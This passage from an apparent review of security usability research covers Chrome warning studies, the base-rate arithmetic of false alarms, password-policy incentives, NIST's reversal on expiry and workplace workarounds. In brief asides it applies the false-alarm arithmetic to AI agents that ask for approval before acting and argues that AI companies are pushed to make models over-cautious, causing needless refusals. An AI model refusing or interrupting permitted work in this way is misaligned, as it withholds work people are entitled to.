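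*Measuring Security Practices* monitored 15,291 laptops and desktops on a university's residential network for six months in 2018. The researchers inferred from network traffic what software each machine ran and how quickly its owner installed updates. They then checked each machine for signs that it had been taken over, and found them on 4.5%.

The recommended habits didn't appear to protect users. Among Windows machines, 7% of those with antivirus software were compromised, compared with 4% of those without it. Compromised machines also received browser updates sooner than clean ones.

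People who take more risks online may be more likely to install antivirus software, and the data don't include the infections it stopped, so the results don't show that the software is harmful. For updates, the researchers found evidence that cause and effect ran the other way. Being compromised seems to have made owners more careful, since they took an average of 18.9 days to update the Chrome browser beforehand and 14.2 days afterwards.

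People's online activity better predicted which machines were compromised. Users of compromised machines visited more websites, and more of those sites were about games. The researchers compare this to driving, where people who spend more time on the road have more accidents. Machines that ran file-sharing programs or Tor, which hides a user's identity, were also compromised more often, though the programs themselves may not have been the cause.

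The study is useful because it measured actual break-ins on people's own computers instead of clicks on fake emails. Its weakness is that it did not assign the habits at random. It also had little chance of detecting a benefit from installing Windows updates promptly, because the typical machine installed them on the day they came out. Comparing people who update within days of each other shows very little about what would happen to someone who never updated.

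## Browser records of how people treat warnings

Browser makers can observe how people respond to real warnings on their own computers, with their own passwords at stake. The records show how often people obey a warning and how they respond when it is changed, but rarely whether an attack was taking place.

### Why certificates fail

A certificate passes the browser's check only if it has the right site name, is in date and leads back to an authority the device trusts. A thief on a café's Wi-Fi or a government that controls the network normally can't produce one that passes. But honest sites also fail if the owner forgot to renew the certificate, got one for a different name or signed it themselves.

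In *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017) looked for the causes in 361 million error reports that volunteers' copies of Chrome sent to Google over a year. They sorted more than 2,000 reports by hand, then wrote rules to sort the rest. They also checked whether Google's web crawler had met the same error on the same website in the previous 30 days. If it hadn't, the fault probably lay with the user's device or network rather than the website.

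The rules assigned a cause to 63% of the reports. Badly run websites, the focus of earlier research, caused only half of the explained errors. The table shows each cause's share of all reports.

| Cause | Windows | Mac | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clock on the user's device | 33.5% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Site left out a certificate linking its own to a trusted authority | 1.3% | 4.8% | 35.8% |
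| Certificate for a different site name | 11.7% | 11.6% | 9.8% |
| Self-signed certificate or untrusted authority | 6.1% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Expired certificate | 4.2% | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| Network filter the device wasn't set up for | 6.6% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Wi-Fi login page | 0.9% | 5.5% | 2.1% |

A computer clock that is behind makes a new certificate look as if it isn't valid yet. Acer and colleagues don't know why so many Windows clocks are wrong, but they suspect dying batteries, malware, and people who set the date back to get around software licences or cheat in games. Offices and schools use network filters to decrypt and inspect traffic, which causes errors because it is technically the same thing an attacker does. Antivirus programs often do this too, and in 2015 a bug in Avast caused about 1.5 million warnings a week.

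Governments ran 65 of the 100 faulty sites that produced the most reports. A tax office that neglects its certificate saves some work but imposes an externality on its visitors, who lose time and learn to click past warnings on a site where an attack could be expensive.

### Rare attacks and a good detector

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let a be the share of connections under attack, d the share of attacks that trigger a warning, and f the share of safe connections that trigger one. The share of warnings that are genuine is

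(a × d) ÷ (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Acer and colleagues cite a false warning rate of 1.54%, which Akhawe, Amann and colleagues (2013) measured on ten American research, university and government networks. Nobody knows the attack rate, but suppose it is one connection in a million and the browser catches every attack. Ten million connections would then produce 10 genuine warnings and about 154,000 false ones, or about one genuine warning in 15,400.

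Only fewer false warnings can raise the share of warnings that are genuine, because the browser in the example already catches every attack. If the false warning rate fell to a hundredth of its level, one warning in 155 would be genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the rate would have to fall to one in a million, the same as the attack rate. The same arithmetic applies to anything that interrupts people over rare dangers, including an AI agent that asks for approval before it acts.

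### Herley's claim about false alarms

Herley wrote that he could find "no evidence of a single user being saved from harm by a certificate error" (quoted in Mother Jones' *You and Your Browser*, 2010). This is a stronger claim than saying that most certificate warnings are false alarms. He argued that phishing sites rarely triggered the warnings because phishers either used no certificate or obtained a valid one.

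The error reports support his view of the typical warning. Acer and colleagues manually examined 100 of the reports their rules couldn't sort and found an ordinary cause for 88. If that small sample is representative, only about 4.5% of all reports remain unexplained, and many of those probably have an innocent cause too.

But 4.5% of 361 million is 16 million reports, which could include many attacks. The data could also be missing attacks, because someone who controls a connection can block the error report, so Acer and colleagues didn't try to count them. *Analyzing Forged SSL Certificates in the Wild* suggests that attackers probably concentrate on particular places or a few valuable sessions, which broad measurements would miss.

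Some warnings have been genuine. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) lists cases from after Herley wrote. Syrians saw certificate warnings when their telecommunications ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users, and people in China saw them during attacks on Google and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These cases show that not every warning is a false alarm, but the paper doesn't report how many people turned back, so they don't show whether the warnings protected anyone.

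Herley's evidence about phishers can also count in favour of the warnings. He says phishers would rather have no certificate than risk triggering a warning. If thieves on public Wi-Fi reason the same way, and enough people obey the warnings, then the warnings prevent attacks that nobody ever sees. No one has measured this deterrent, and it may be small, but the possibility makes a lack of rescued users weak evidence that the warnings are useless.

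### Laboratory results and real browsing

Akhawe and Felt trace the idea of the "oblivious" user to laboratory studies, the best known of which is *Crying Wolf* (2009), by Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues. They asked 100 participants to look up information online and showed them warnings along the way. On a bank's website, 55% clicked through the warning in Firefox 3 and 90% clicked through the one in Internet Explorer 7. The rates were only slightly higher on a university library's website, at 60% and 100%.

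Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the study with a more representative group. On the bank's website, 80% of participants clicked through a later Firefox warning and 72% clicked through the Internet Explorer warning. Over 40% said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. LERSSE's *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011), a summary from the research group behind the replication, adds that participants often acted differently from how they said they would at home.

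This isn't proof, because people who have just been careless have a motive to blame the laboratory. An earlier experiment by Schechter and colleagues is more convincing because it compares behaviour. Of its 57 participants, 53% clicked through a warning at a bank's website, but the figure was only 36% among those using their own passwords rather than invented ones.

Akhawe and Felt avoided the problem by counting what happened to 25.4 million real warnings in 2013. The table gives the click-through rates.

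| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People obeyed most warnings of each kind except Chrome's certificate warning. The figure for Firefox's certificate warning is the least reliable because it comes from 10,976 warnings shown to people testing an unfinished version of the browser, compared with 16.7 million warnings for Chrome's. All the data came from people who had agreed to share it. Akhawe and Felt think such people may be less cautious than average, in which case users as a whole ignore warnings less often than these figures suggest.

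### The oblivious user

These figures fit Herley's view better than the claim that users will pick dancing pigs over security every time. The malware and phishing warnings come from a list of dangerous sites that is very rarely wrong, while certificate warnings are usually false alarms. In both browsers, people obeyed the malware and phishing warnings far more often than the certificate warnings.

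But accuracy doesn't explain why Chrome's users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox's. Part of the difference may come from how the browsers counted. Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a faulty site, while Chrome showed the warning again on later visits. If someone turns back from one faulty site and visits a second one nine times, Chrome records nine click-throughs in ten warnings and Firefox records one in two for the same behavior.

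In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt (2016) randomly assigned Chrome users to six versions of the browser, which remembered a user's decision about a warning for anything from a single session to three months. People obeyed between 56% and 70% of warnings, depending on the version. Click-through rates are therefore a poor measure of how careful people are, unless the browsers being compared remember decisions for the same length of time.

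If a browser stores a user's decision to click through a warning for longer, it shows fewer false alarms, but it also prolongs the harm if the user accepted a real attack. Weinberger and Felt looked for a compromise by tracking how often people who had clicked through a warning later obeyed the same one, which they took as a sign of regret. Chrome then adopted a fixed time limit. It also deletes the decision early if the site presents a valid certificate, since an attacker who has now gone may have caused the earlier warning.

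Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings about untrusted issuers, the most common error, but only 57% of warnings about expired certificates. One reason may be that an expired certificate is a surprise on a site that worked the week before. Akhawe and Felt favour warning fatigue as the explanation, because people also dismissed the most common error fastest, half the time in under two seconds. But a quick click on a familiar warning at a familiar site may be sensible, and timing alone doesn't show whether a click came from fatigue or reasonable judgment.

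Firefox users who reached the last step before a faulty site unticked the box for remembering their decision 21% of the time, so some of them were paying attention even as they went ahead. Chrome users rarely sought more information, clicking "Help me understand" on 1.6% of certificate warnings.

Technical knowledge didn't make people more likely to heed warnings either. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% on Windows. Linux has fewer viruses but offers no extra protection against a fake bank page, so these users may have been overconfident.

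Akhawe and Felt recommended asking people for their reasons right after they see a real warning. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) reports a survey of this kind with more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users. Their reasons were varied and depended on the situation, and no single failing, such as habit, explained most of the bad decisions. This is evidence against blaming everything on fatigue, though people who click out of habit may not realise it and may think up a better reason when asked.

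### The redesigned warning

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues at Google (2014) next tested how much of the gap between the browsers came from the look of the warnings. They copied Firefox's warning into Chrome and showed it to randomly chosen users, who clicked through 56% of the time, compared with 68% for Chrome's own warning. Appearance therefore accounted for 12 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. The researchers estimated that Firefox's final confirmation box, which they didn't copy, might account for another eight.

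Several popular design ideas failed. A picture of a policeman staring at the user made no useful difference, and one of a criminal lowered the click-through rate by just over one percentage point. Requiring an extra click hardly deterred anyone, since 98% of the people who took the first step past the copied warning also took the second.

In 2014 Felt and Ainslie's team replaced Chrome's warning. The old text described a certificate from an entity that the operating system didn't trust. The new heading was "Your connection is not private", followed by one sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards. The team also made the option to go back a bright blue button and hid the link to the site until the user clicked a grey "Advanced" link.

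A test on users of pre-release versions of Chrome compared combinations of warning text and layout to separate their effects. With the old text and layout, people obeyed 30.9% of warnings. The new text alone raised this to 32.1%, and the new text and layout together raised it to 58.3%. After the full release, the share of warnings people obeyed in ordinary use rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't be the main explanation.

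The new text barely improved people's understanding of the warning. In short online surveys, Felt and colleagues asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked malware or a hacker reading the email. With the new text, 49% correctly chose the hacker, up from 38%, but guessing between the two answers would score about 50%. When asked what a hacker could see after a warning at Bank of America's website, only 18% correctly chose bank statements, the same as with the old text. Most chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computers.

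People did understand that a warning on a banking site is more likely to mean an attack than one on a film site, whichever version of the text they saw. This is because banks maintain their certificates and their sites seldom cause false alarms.

### Obedience without understanding

Felt and colleagues cared more about users understanding warnings than obeying them, but settled for obedience when they couldn't get both. There is a good case for this, because half of the decisions in Chrome took about two seconds, which is too short to explain how someone might intercept a connection. People who don't understand a risk may also still want the browser to steer them away from it.

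But when most warnings are false alarms, obeying them mostly wastes time. Suppose the redesign makes 250,000 more people turn back for every million warnings. If one warning in 15,400 is genuine, as in the earlier example, about 16 of those people avoid an attack and the rest give up a safe page. If each of them loses one minute, that comes to 257 hours for every attack avoided, or about $3,700 at the $14.50 an hour that Herley uses. That is too much to prevent the theft of a card number when the bank will refund the charges, but it is worthwhile for a Syrian activist whose messages could put her in prison.

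The result depends heavily on the assumed attack rate. If attacks were ten times as common, the price would fall to about $370. The result also assumes that the new layout works as well during real attacks as during false alarms, which Felt and colleagues couldn't check. Some people may have thought there was no way past the warning and switched browsers. The team saw no complaints about this on Chrome's help pages, but people who gave up may not have complained.

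The redesign's effect is also hard to explain on Herley's account. The risk stayed the same, and continuing past the warning took only one more click. If users had been clicking through because they had weighed the risk against the trouble of stopping, rearranging two buttons shouldn't have changed so many decisions. Many of the earlier decisions to click through were probably not considered judgements, even if ignoring the warning was usually right.

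When a browser removes false alarms, users don't have to decide whether to heed them. Acer and colleagues had Chrome for Android fetch missing linking certificates automatically, and the share of the platform's certificate errors caused by missing certificates fell from 36% to 3%. For wrong clocks, they replaced the general warning with one that told people to correct the time. People did so in 53% of cases, compared with 4% under the general warning. The clear instruction surely helped, but so did the fact that users can't click through the clock warning. Acer and colleagues expected four such changes to replace about a quarter of all Chrome's certificate warnings.

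### Warnings about unencrypted sites

Chrome used to show a full-page warning for a site with a faulty certificate, but only a "Not Secure" label beside the address of a site with no encryption at all. Browsers could hardly show the full-page warning for every unencrypted site while much of the web was unencrypted. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 30% to 45% of the pages people opened in Chrome were encrypted in 2015, but that the share had reached 95% to 99% by about 2020.

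In October 2026, Chrome began to ask all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain that people overlook Chrome's label on such sites and that it appears only after their data has been exposed. Some unencrypted connections also end too quickly for the label to appear, as when an old address redirects to an encrypted one. An attacker needs only one such connection to send the user to a different site.

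Nearly all of the new warnings are still false alarms, since an unencrypted site is seldom under attack when a user visits it. Chrome's engineers have therefore tried to keep the warnings rare, and the browser shows one only once per site. According to *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026), it repeats the warning only if the user has stayed away from the site for at least two weeks. Chrome doesn't warn about private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, which can't easily get a trusted certificate and which only someone on the same network could attack. The engineers also asked the companies behind the most unencrypted traffic to switch to encryption before the change.

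In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Early figures from the full release are lower, with nearly 95% of desktop users seeing none in a given week and under 1% seeing three or more. If the roughly 5% who see any saw two each and spent ten seconds on each, the average across all desktop users would be about one second a week. That is very little effort by Herley's standards, so the warnings wouldn't have to prevent much harm to be worthwhile. Google hasn't published how many people click through the warnings or how many attacks they stop.

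Chrome's next full-page warning is aimed at the people who run websites and issue certificates. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of a common type, P-256, as part of a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Any site whose certificate depends on such a key will need a new certificate from an authority that uses a different type of key, or its visitors will see the warning.

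Here the threat of a warning is meant to make sites change their certificates. Users will see no warnings if every site does so in time, but visitors to any site that doesn't will lose time over a decision they had no part in, and most will be in no immediate danger. Chrome did something similar in early 2017, when it stopped accepting certificates signed with SHA-1, an outdated method. These certificates accounted for 9.4% of all certificate error reports in February and March, and 2.7% by June. The pressure seems to have worked within a few months, but in the meantime it added to the false alarms that teach people to ignore warnings.

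## Password policies and the incentives of those who write them

Google can count how often Chrome interrupts people, and it has a reason to care because annoyed users can switch to another browser. A university that makes students change their passwords every six months is unlikely to lose any of them over it. This difference may explain why some organisations keep rules that take more time than they save.

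### Which sites set the strictest rules

Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Where Do Security Policies Come From?*, compared the password rules of 75 American websites, including shops, banks, universities and government agencies. They scored each site by the weakest password its rules allowed:

strength in bits = minimum length × log₂(size of the smallest character set allowed)

A six-digit PIN scores 6 × log₂ 10, or 19.9 bits. Eight characters with uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits score 8 × log₂ 62, or 47.6 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses needed to try every possibility. But people don't choose passwords at random, so the score measures the burden on users better than it measures safety. "Pa$$w0rd" satisfies a 52-bit rule but is probably easier to guess than "hwlbzu", which satisfies only a 28-bit rule.

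| Sites | Median strength required |
|---|---|
| Commercial (.com) | 19.9 bits |
| Banks and brokerages | 31.0 bits |
| Universities (.edu) | 43.7 bits |
| Government (.gov) | 47.6 bits |
| Accept advertising / do not | 19.9 / 41.4 bits |
| Users can go elsewhere / cannot | 19.9 / 41.5 bits |

The sites with the most to protect did not have the strictest password rules. Phishers set up 32,205 fake PayPal sites in 2009, more than for any other company in the comparison, yet PayPal required only 27 bits of password strength. The IRS had 3,712 fake sites and required 47 bits. Fidelity managed $1.4 trillion and accepted a six-digit PIN, while USAJobs, the government's recruitment site, required 52.7 bits.

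Competition for users predicted the rules much better. Sites had weaker requirements if they accepted advertising, paid Google to advertise their own name, or had users who could easily go elsewhere. Florêncio and Herley reason that Amazon loses a sale when a customer can't remember her password, so someone there will object to a strict rule, whereas a university loses nothing when a student can't log in. Forced password changes followed the same pattern, and every site they list with a fixed expiry period belonged to a university or government agency.

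### What a comparison of sites can prove

The comparison is good evidence that a site with a lot to protect can do without strict password rules, as PayPal and Fidelity do. But they manage this partly by locking accounts after wrong guesses and looking for fraud, which a university with fewer engineers may not be able to do as well. Strict rules also give a site some protection if a thief steals its password file, though the site could guard the file better instead.

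The study is weaker evidence that competition *causes* lenient rules. Most of the sites that compete for users belong to companies, and most of the others belong to universities or government agencies, so another difference between these groups could produce the same correlation. For example, universities and agencies may be under more pressure to follow official guidelines, a possibility that Florêncio and Herley mention but don't test.

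Some sites also do not fit the explanation well. USAJobs had strict rules although its users could look for work elsewhere. Most of the banks carried no ads for other companies, and their customers had usually joined before opening an online account, but their rules were still milder than the universities'. Florêncio and Herley can explain the brokerages' rules, because brokerages earn commission when customers log in and trade. A better test would follow sites over time to see whether their rules loosen when a competitor appears.

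Florêncio and Herley also say that larger sites have weaker rules, but this depends on comparing them with universities. Among the sites they chose by traffic, those ranked around 1,000th had the weakest rules, with a median of 8.3 bits. Georgia Tech's *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* likewise found stricter rules at top-ranked sites than at lower-ranked ones. It also found that 12% of sites accepted a single character as a password, in many cases because of the default settings of the software they were built on, so some password policies may not have been chosen by anyone.

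### A model of blame asymmetry

Florêncio and Herley conclude that "the watchers must be watched", because security staff can make their own job easier by burdening everyone else. The underlying problem is that the people who set rules are blamed for breaches but not for the effort users spend following them. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how this leads to too many rules.

Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees whose time is worth $30 an hour. Each security rule takes each employee an hour a year, which costs the firm $300,000. A breach would cost the firm $10 million. With no rules, the chance of a breach is 20% a year, and each new rule halves it. If Δp is the reduction in that chance, the firm should add a rule only if

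Δp × $10,000,000 > $300,000

so the rule must cut the chance by more than three percentage points. The security officer makes a different calculation. A breach would cost her $500,000, because she would probably lose her job, and each rule costs her $1,000 worth of trouble to write and defend. She adds a rule if

Δp × $500,000 > $1,000

and a cut of just over 0.2 points is enough.

| Rules | Chance of a breach | Expected breach loss | Staff time | Total cost to the firm | Officer's gain from the latest rule |
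|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $2,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 | – |
| 1 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $1,300,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | 5% | $500,000 | $600,000 | $1,100,000 | $25,000 |
| 3 | 2.5% | $250,000 | $900,000 | $1,150,000 | $12,500 |
| 6 | 0.31% | $31,250 | $1,800,000 | $1,831,250 | $1,563 |
| 7 | 0.16% | $15,625 | $2,100,000 | $2,115,625 | $781 |

The firm would do best with two rules, but the officer stops at six. The last four cost $1.2 million a year in staff time and prevent about $470,000 in losses, a net loss of about $730,000. Six rules still cost the firm less than having none, so the officer can truthfully say that her rules as a whole pay for themselves, and the waste is visible only when someone examines the rules one at a time.

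The policy writer adds too many rules because a breach costs her 5% of what it costs the firm, while a rule costs her only a third of 1% of what it costs the firm. If the firm cut her bonus by $14,000 for every rule, she would stop at two. At a company like Amazon, colleagues who worry about lost sales can have a similar effect by making each rule harder to defend. An AI company has the same incentive to make its models too cautious if the public blames it for harmful answers but not for needless refusals.

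Bad information can produce the same result without any selfishness. An officer who counted every hour of staff time but believed an inflated estimate of $40 million per breach would add four rules. In the model, employees are also assumed to obey every rule and to agree on how much each one helps. In practice Δp is usually unknown, so it is easy to defend a rule that does very little.

### Why rules are seldom retired

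A security officer who wanted to drop a rule would struggle to show that it was useless. Herley argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no observation can prove a security measure unnecessary. A breach proves that a system was insecure, but a year without one doesn't prove that it was secure, because the breach may come next year. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but someone who thinks such passwords are unsafe can reply that he has been lucky.

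A more modest claim, that a rule improves security, is almost as hard to refute. Suppose a researcher compares people who follow the rule with people who don't and finds no difference. A defender of the rule can say that it is a backup that matters only when other defenses fail, that attackers are using an easier route for now, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the data. If the attack hits one user in a million each year, that last reply will be right about any study of ordinary size. According to Herley, the list of rules can therefore grow with evidence of new attacks but can never shrink.

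Rules then accumulate until nobody can follow them all. A different password for every account is one way to stop a theft at one site from affecting another, but experts often treat it as the only way. For someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords, it would mean memorising 4,525 bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. (The passwords take up 4,000 bits, and the other 525 are for remembering which belongs to which account.)

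Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a rule should make a visible difference. If those conditions arise and the difference doesn't appear, the rule has failed.

Herley's argument is sound, but it proves less than it seems to. An organisation only needs to show that a rule's benefit is smaller than its burden, not that the rule has no benefit. Herley did this himself in his 2009 calculation about reading links.

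Fear of blame may be a bigger obstacle to dropping a password rule than logic. If a security officer drops a rule and a breach follows, her colleagues may blame her whether or not the rule would have prevented it, whereas keeping the rule needs no explanation. Adding a rule after a breach also looks like a response, even when the rule is irrelevant to the breach. Florêncio and Herley describe an attacker who stole 32 million passwords from the website RockYou, which had stored them in readable form. RockYou then told users to choose longer and more complicated passwords, although the thief could have read those just as easily.

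### The case for the security officer

Security officers have good reasons for caution that the model leaves out. A breach can ruin a firm, and a firm may reasonably pay more than its average loss to avoid ruin. Breaches also hurt people outside the firm. If each breach in the model cost customers another $20 million, the best number of rules overall would be four. The officer's extra caution would then partly make up for the firm's neglect of its customers, though the officer's six rules would still be too many.

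Some officers also have little choice. In *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*, Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023) asked German firms why they still made staff change their passwords regularly. The two main reasons were that someone else, such as a business partner or an authority, still required it, and that firms believed it improved security. Some firms also lacked the means to watch for signs of stolen passwords, which the government recommended instead. An officer who drops a rule that an auditor expects may have to justify herself, even if the auditor's checklist is out of date.

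Security chiefs also risk personal liability. In 2022 an American jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after hackers took data on 57 million people. He received probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's defences. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025.

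These cases give officers a reason to be honest, but not to write more rules. Sullivan's crime was hiding a breach, not failing to prevent it. The part of the SolarWinds case that lasted until 2025 was about a public statement that allegedly overstated the company's security, including its password practices. A strict rule that staff ignore could therefore increase an officer's legal risk if the company advertises it. Officers who fear liability may still feel safer with a long list of rules to show a court.

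### Forced password changes

Password expiry forces people to choose a new password at fixed intervals, so an attacker who has stolen a password should lose access at the next change. This purpose is specific enough to make expiry a good test of these arguments. Herley asks for this kind of claim, in which it is clear when the rule should make a difference.

In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested password expiration using scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which made users change their passwords every three months. They cracked enough passwords to study 7,752 accounts, then used a program to try to work out a later password from an earlier one. The program made small changes of the kind people make, such as replacing 1 with 2 or moving a symbol from the end to the beginning.

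With unlimited guesses, the program found 41% of the later passwords, taking under three seconds each on average. Using a shorter list of changes, meant for login pages that block repeated guesses, it found 17% in fewer than five guesses on average. Even among the fifth of accounts with the strongest passwords, it found 40%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have put a lot of effort into one good password may not want to do it again three months later.

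The 41% is probably somewhat high for the university as a whole, because the researchers could study only accounts where they had cracked at least one password. Even if the program had failed on all the other accounts, the figure would still have been about 31%. Expiry does some good, since most of the new passwords resisted this particular attack, but it doesn't stop a thief who uses the password at once.

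The burden of password expiry is easier to estimate. If each change takes five minutes, including the failed logins that follow, four changes a year take 20 minutes. That is nine times the 2.22 minutes a year that the average user loses to phishing, by Herley's figures. An employer may have far more to lose than a user's time, but to justify expiry it would have to believe that thieves often steal its passwords and then wait weeks to use them. Zhang and colleagues suggest dropping expiry, perhaps in exchange for one much stronger password. This is close to the "effort-neutral" advice that Herley later proposed.

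### NIST changes its mind

The most influential password rules in America come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. Its 2004 guidelines advised people to use complex passwords and change them regularly, and companies, universities and federal agencies largely followed them. NIST reversed both pieces of advice in 2017. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024) quotes NIST's explanation that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them, and often just increase a number in the old one, which an attacker can do too.

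NIST's 2017 guidelines said that organisations "should not" require regular password changes, which in NIST's vocabulary discourages the practice without forbidding it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) say "shall not", so an organisation that requires regular changes no longer conforms. Organisations must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. The revision also forbids them from requiring a mixture of character types.

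The new guidelines reduce some demands on users but increase others. The minimum password length rises from eight characters to 15, but stays at eight when the site also requires two-factor login. The guidelines also give more work to websites, which must reject common passwords, limit the number of guesses and store passwords in a form that is hard to crack.

NIST's reversal suggests that Herley is too pessimistic when he says that no argument can get a security measure dropped. Evidence about how people choose passwords persuaded the agency to change its mind. But the first reversal came seven years after Zhang and colleagues' study, and an outright ban took another eight. The latest revision alone took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 comments (NIST, 2025).

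### Who still has the old rules

Apthorpe and colleagues read the published password policies of 135 leading colleges and universities in the United States and Canada, and found that mandatory password changes and rules about character types were both still common. Universities can keep these rules because NIST's guidelines don't bind them (Apthorpe, 2025).

Germany's information security agency dropped its advice that passwords should expire in 2020. When Gerlitz and colleagues surveyed people from 80 companies in January 2023, 45% said their company still forced regular changes. This was a clear improvement on 2019, when only two of 83 participants explicitly said their company did not force them. But the researchers recruited through the agency's newsletter, whose readers are more likely than most to have heard about the change, so the share of all German companies that still force regular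 changes may well be higher.

Rules about character types have also survived on public websites. Princeton's *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* (2022) found that very few popular sites followed researchers' recommendations. Of the 120 sites it examined, 45% required particular types of character, which annoys users, and 75% failed to block the most common passwords, which are the easiest to guess.

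The latest measurement, *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update* (2025), found that 67% of the leading websites tested restricted the new password when a user changed it, and 74% did so when a user reset a forgotten one. These figures don't show how many sites break NIST's guidelines, because many of the restrictions were minimum lengths, which NIST also requires. One site accepted a hyphen in a reset password but rejected it in a changed one, which suggests nobody had compared the two rules. Some sites let users opt in to password expiry, which burdens them less than mandatory expiry.

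Password expiry has lasted longest at organizations whose users can't easily leave. Florêncio and Herley found no commercial site that required it in 2010, while many universities and employers kept it long after the official advice had changed. This fits their explanation, although auditors and old contracts probably account for part of the difference.

### Advice that outlives its reasons

In November 2025 a group of current and former security chiefs and other specialists published an open letter on the website Hacklore, asking people to stop repeating outdated tips. These included avoiding public Wi-Fi, never charging a phone at a public USB port, clearing cookies and changing passwords regularly. The group argued that the attacks these tips prevent are rare, and that the tips distract people from more useful steps such as installing updates and turning on two-factor login. They evidently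 thought that many people had still not heard of NIST's reversal eight years earlier.

A letter like this may mostly reach people who already agree with it. *Echoes in the Digital Abyss* (Dennison, Contractor and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,159 users of the social network X who had posted or shared messages about security and privacy in 2022 and 2023. Most belonged to close groups already interested in technology or security. But the study left out the followers of most very large accounts, including popular news sites, and other people may hear about security through those accounts.

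The people who write advice may also never learn that it has failed. Governments tell owners of home devices to change the default password, which was sensible advice for the cameras that Mirai took over in 2016. To see what happens when people try it, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026), in *Am I Just Dumb?*, gave 28 people in the Netherlands official advice and a selection of six bestselling devices. As far as the researchers could tell, none of the six had a default password of the kind the advice describes. The closest was a code on a printer, which was different for each printer.

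The participants made 84 attempts to change a default password. They found no password setting in 33 attempts, and in 50 they found the password for their online account with the manufacturer rather than the default password. In 49 of those 50, they believed they had followed the advice. The researchers had told everyone that some settings might not exist, but the participants blamed themselves, and none concluded that the advice didn't apply.

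If people at home react the same way, the agencies responsible will hear few complaints. Van Harten and colleagues cite interviews with 21 writers of security advice, which found that they rarely test their advice on its intended readers and tend to overestimate how easy it is to follow. The time readers lose doesn't come out of these writers' budgets, just as staff time doesn't come out of the officer's budget in the model.

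Six bestselling devices can't represent everything in people's homes, and the advice still fits many older cameras and routers. An agency could name the models the advice applies to, so that only their owners are asked to follow it. Van Harten and colleagues would prefer manufacturers to make devices secure from the start, so that owners have nothing to change.

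## Workplace studies of workarounds and unapproved tools

Employees who can't follow a security rule still have to finish their work, and their managers judge them mainly on that. They often find a workaround, a way of getting the work done that breaks or sidesteps the rule. Employees have good reason to keep quiet about workarounds, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who interviewed staff or watched them at work.

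### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that employees weigh the effort a rule takes against the benefit to themselves and their organisation. Each employee will put only a limited amount of effort into security, which they call the compliance budget, and starts to ignore the rules after reaching that limit.

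In her slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse lists two things that use up the budget. One is physical and mental effort, such as typing and remembering passwords. The other is interruption, when a security step delays a task, makes it fail or forces the employee to start again. The effort people feel they are making matters more than the effort an observer would measure, and it adds up across tasks. One of her examples is 30 minutes a day spent logging in, about 6% of an eight-hour day.

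A new rule can therefore reduce compliance with an old one. An employee who is told to start labelling documents may do so, which her manager can see, but stop using an encrypted drive, which he is less likely to notice. Herley's comparison of attention to a common pasture allows for this effect, but his inequality doesn't, because it applies to each rule separately.

According to Sasse, staff who have used up their compliance budget email restricted documents to each other, keep passwords in email folders, and stop their screens from locking with "mouse-jigglers" or toy dipping birds. Others obey the rules by avoiding the work, a loss that a count of broken rules would miss. They stop answering email from home, refuse a company laptop, or no longer work with people outside the organisation.

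Seventeen interviews can show that people think about security in this way, but not that effort spent on one rule reduces compliance with another. Employees who judged each rule separately and skipped the tiresome ones would give much the same answers. An employer could distinguish the two explanations by giving a new rule to a random half of its staff and checking whether they became more careless about the old ones.

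### Deadlines and permissions

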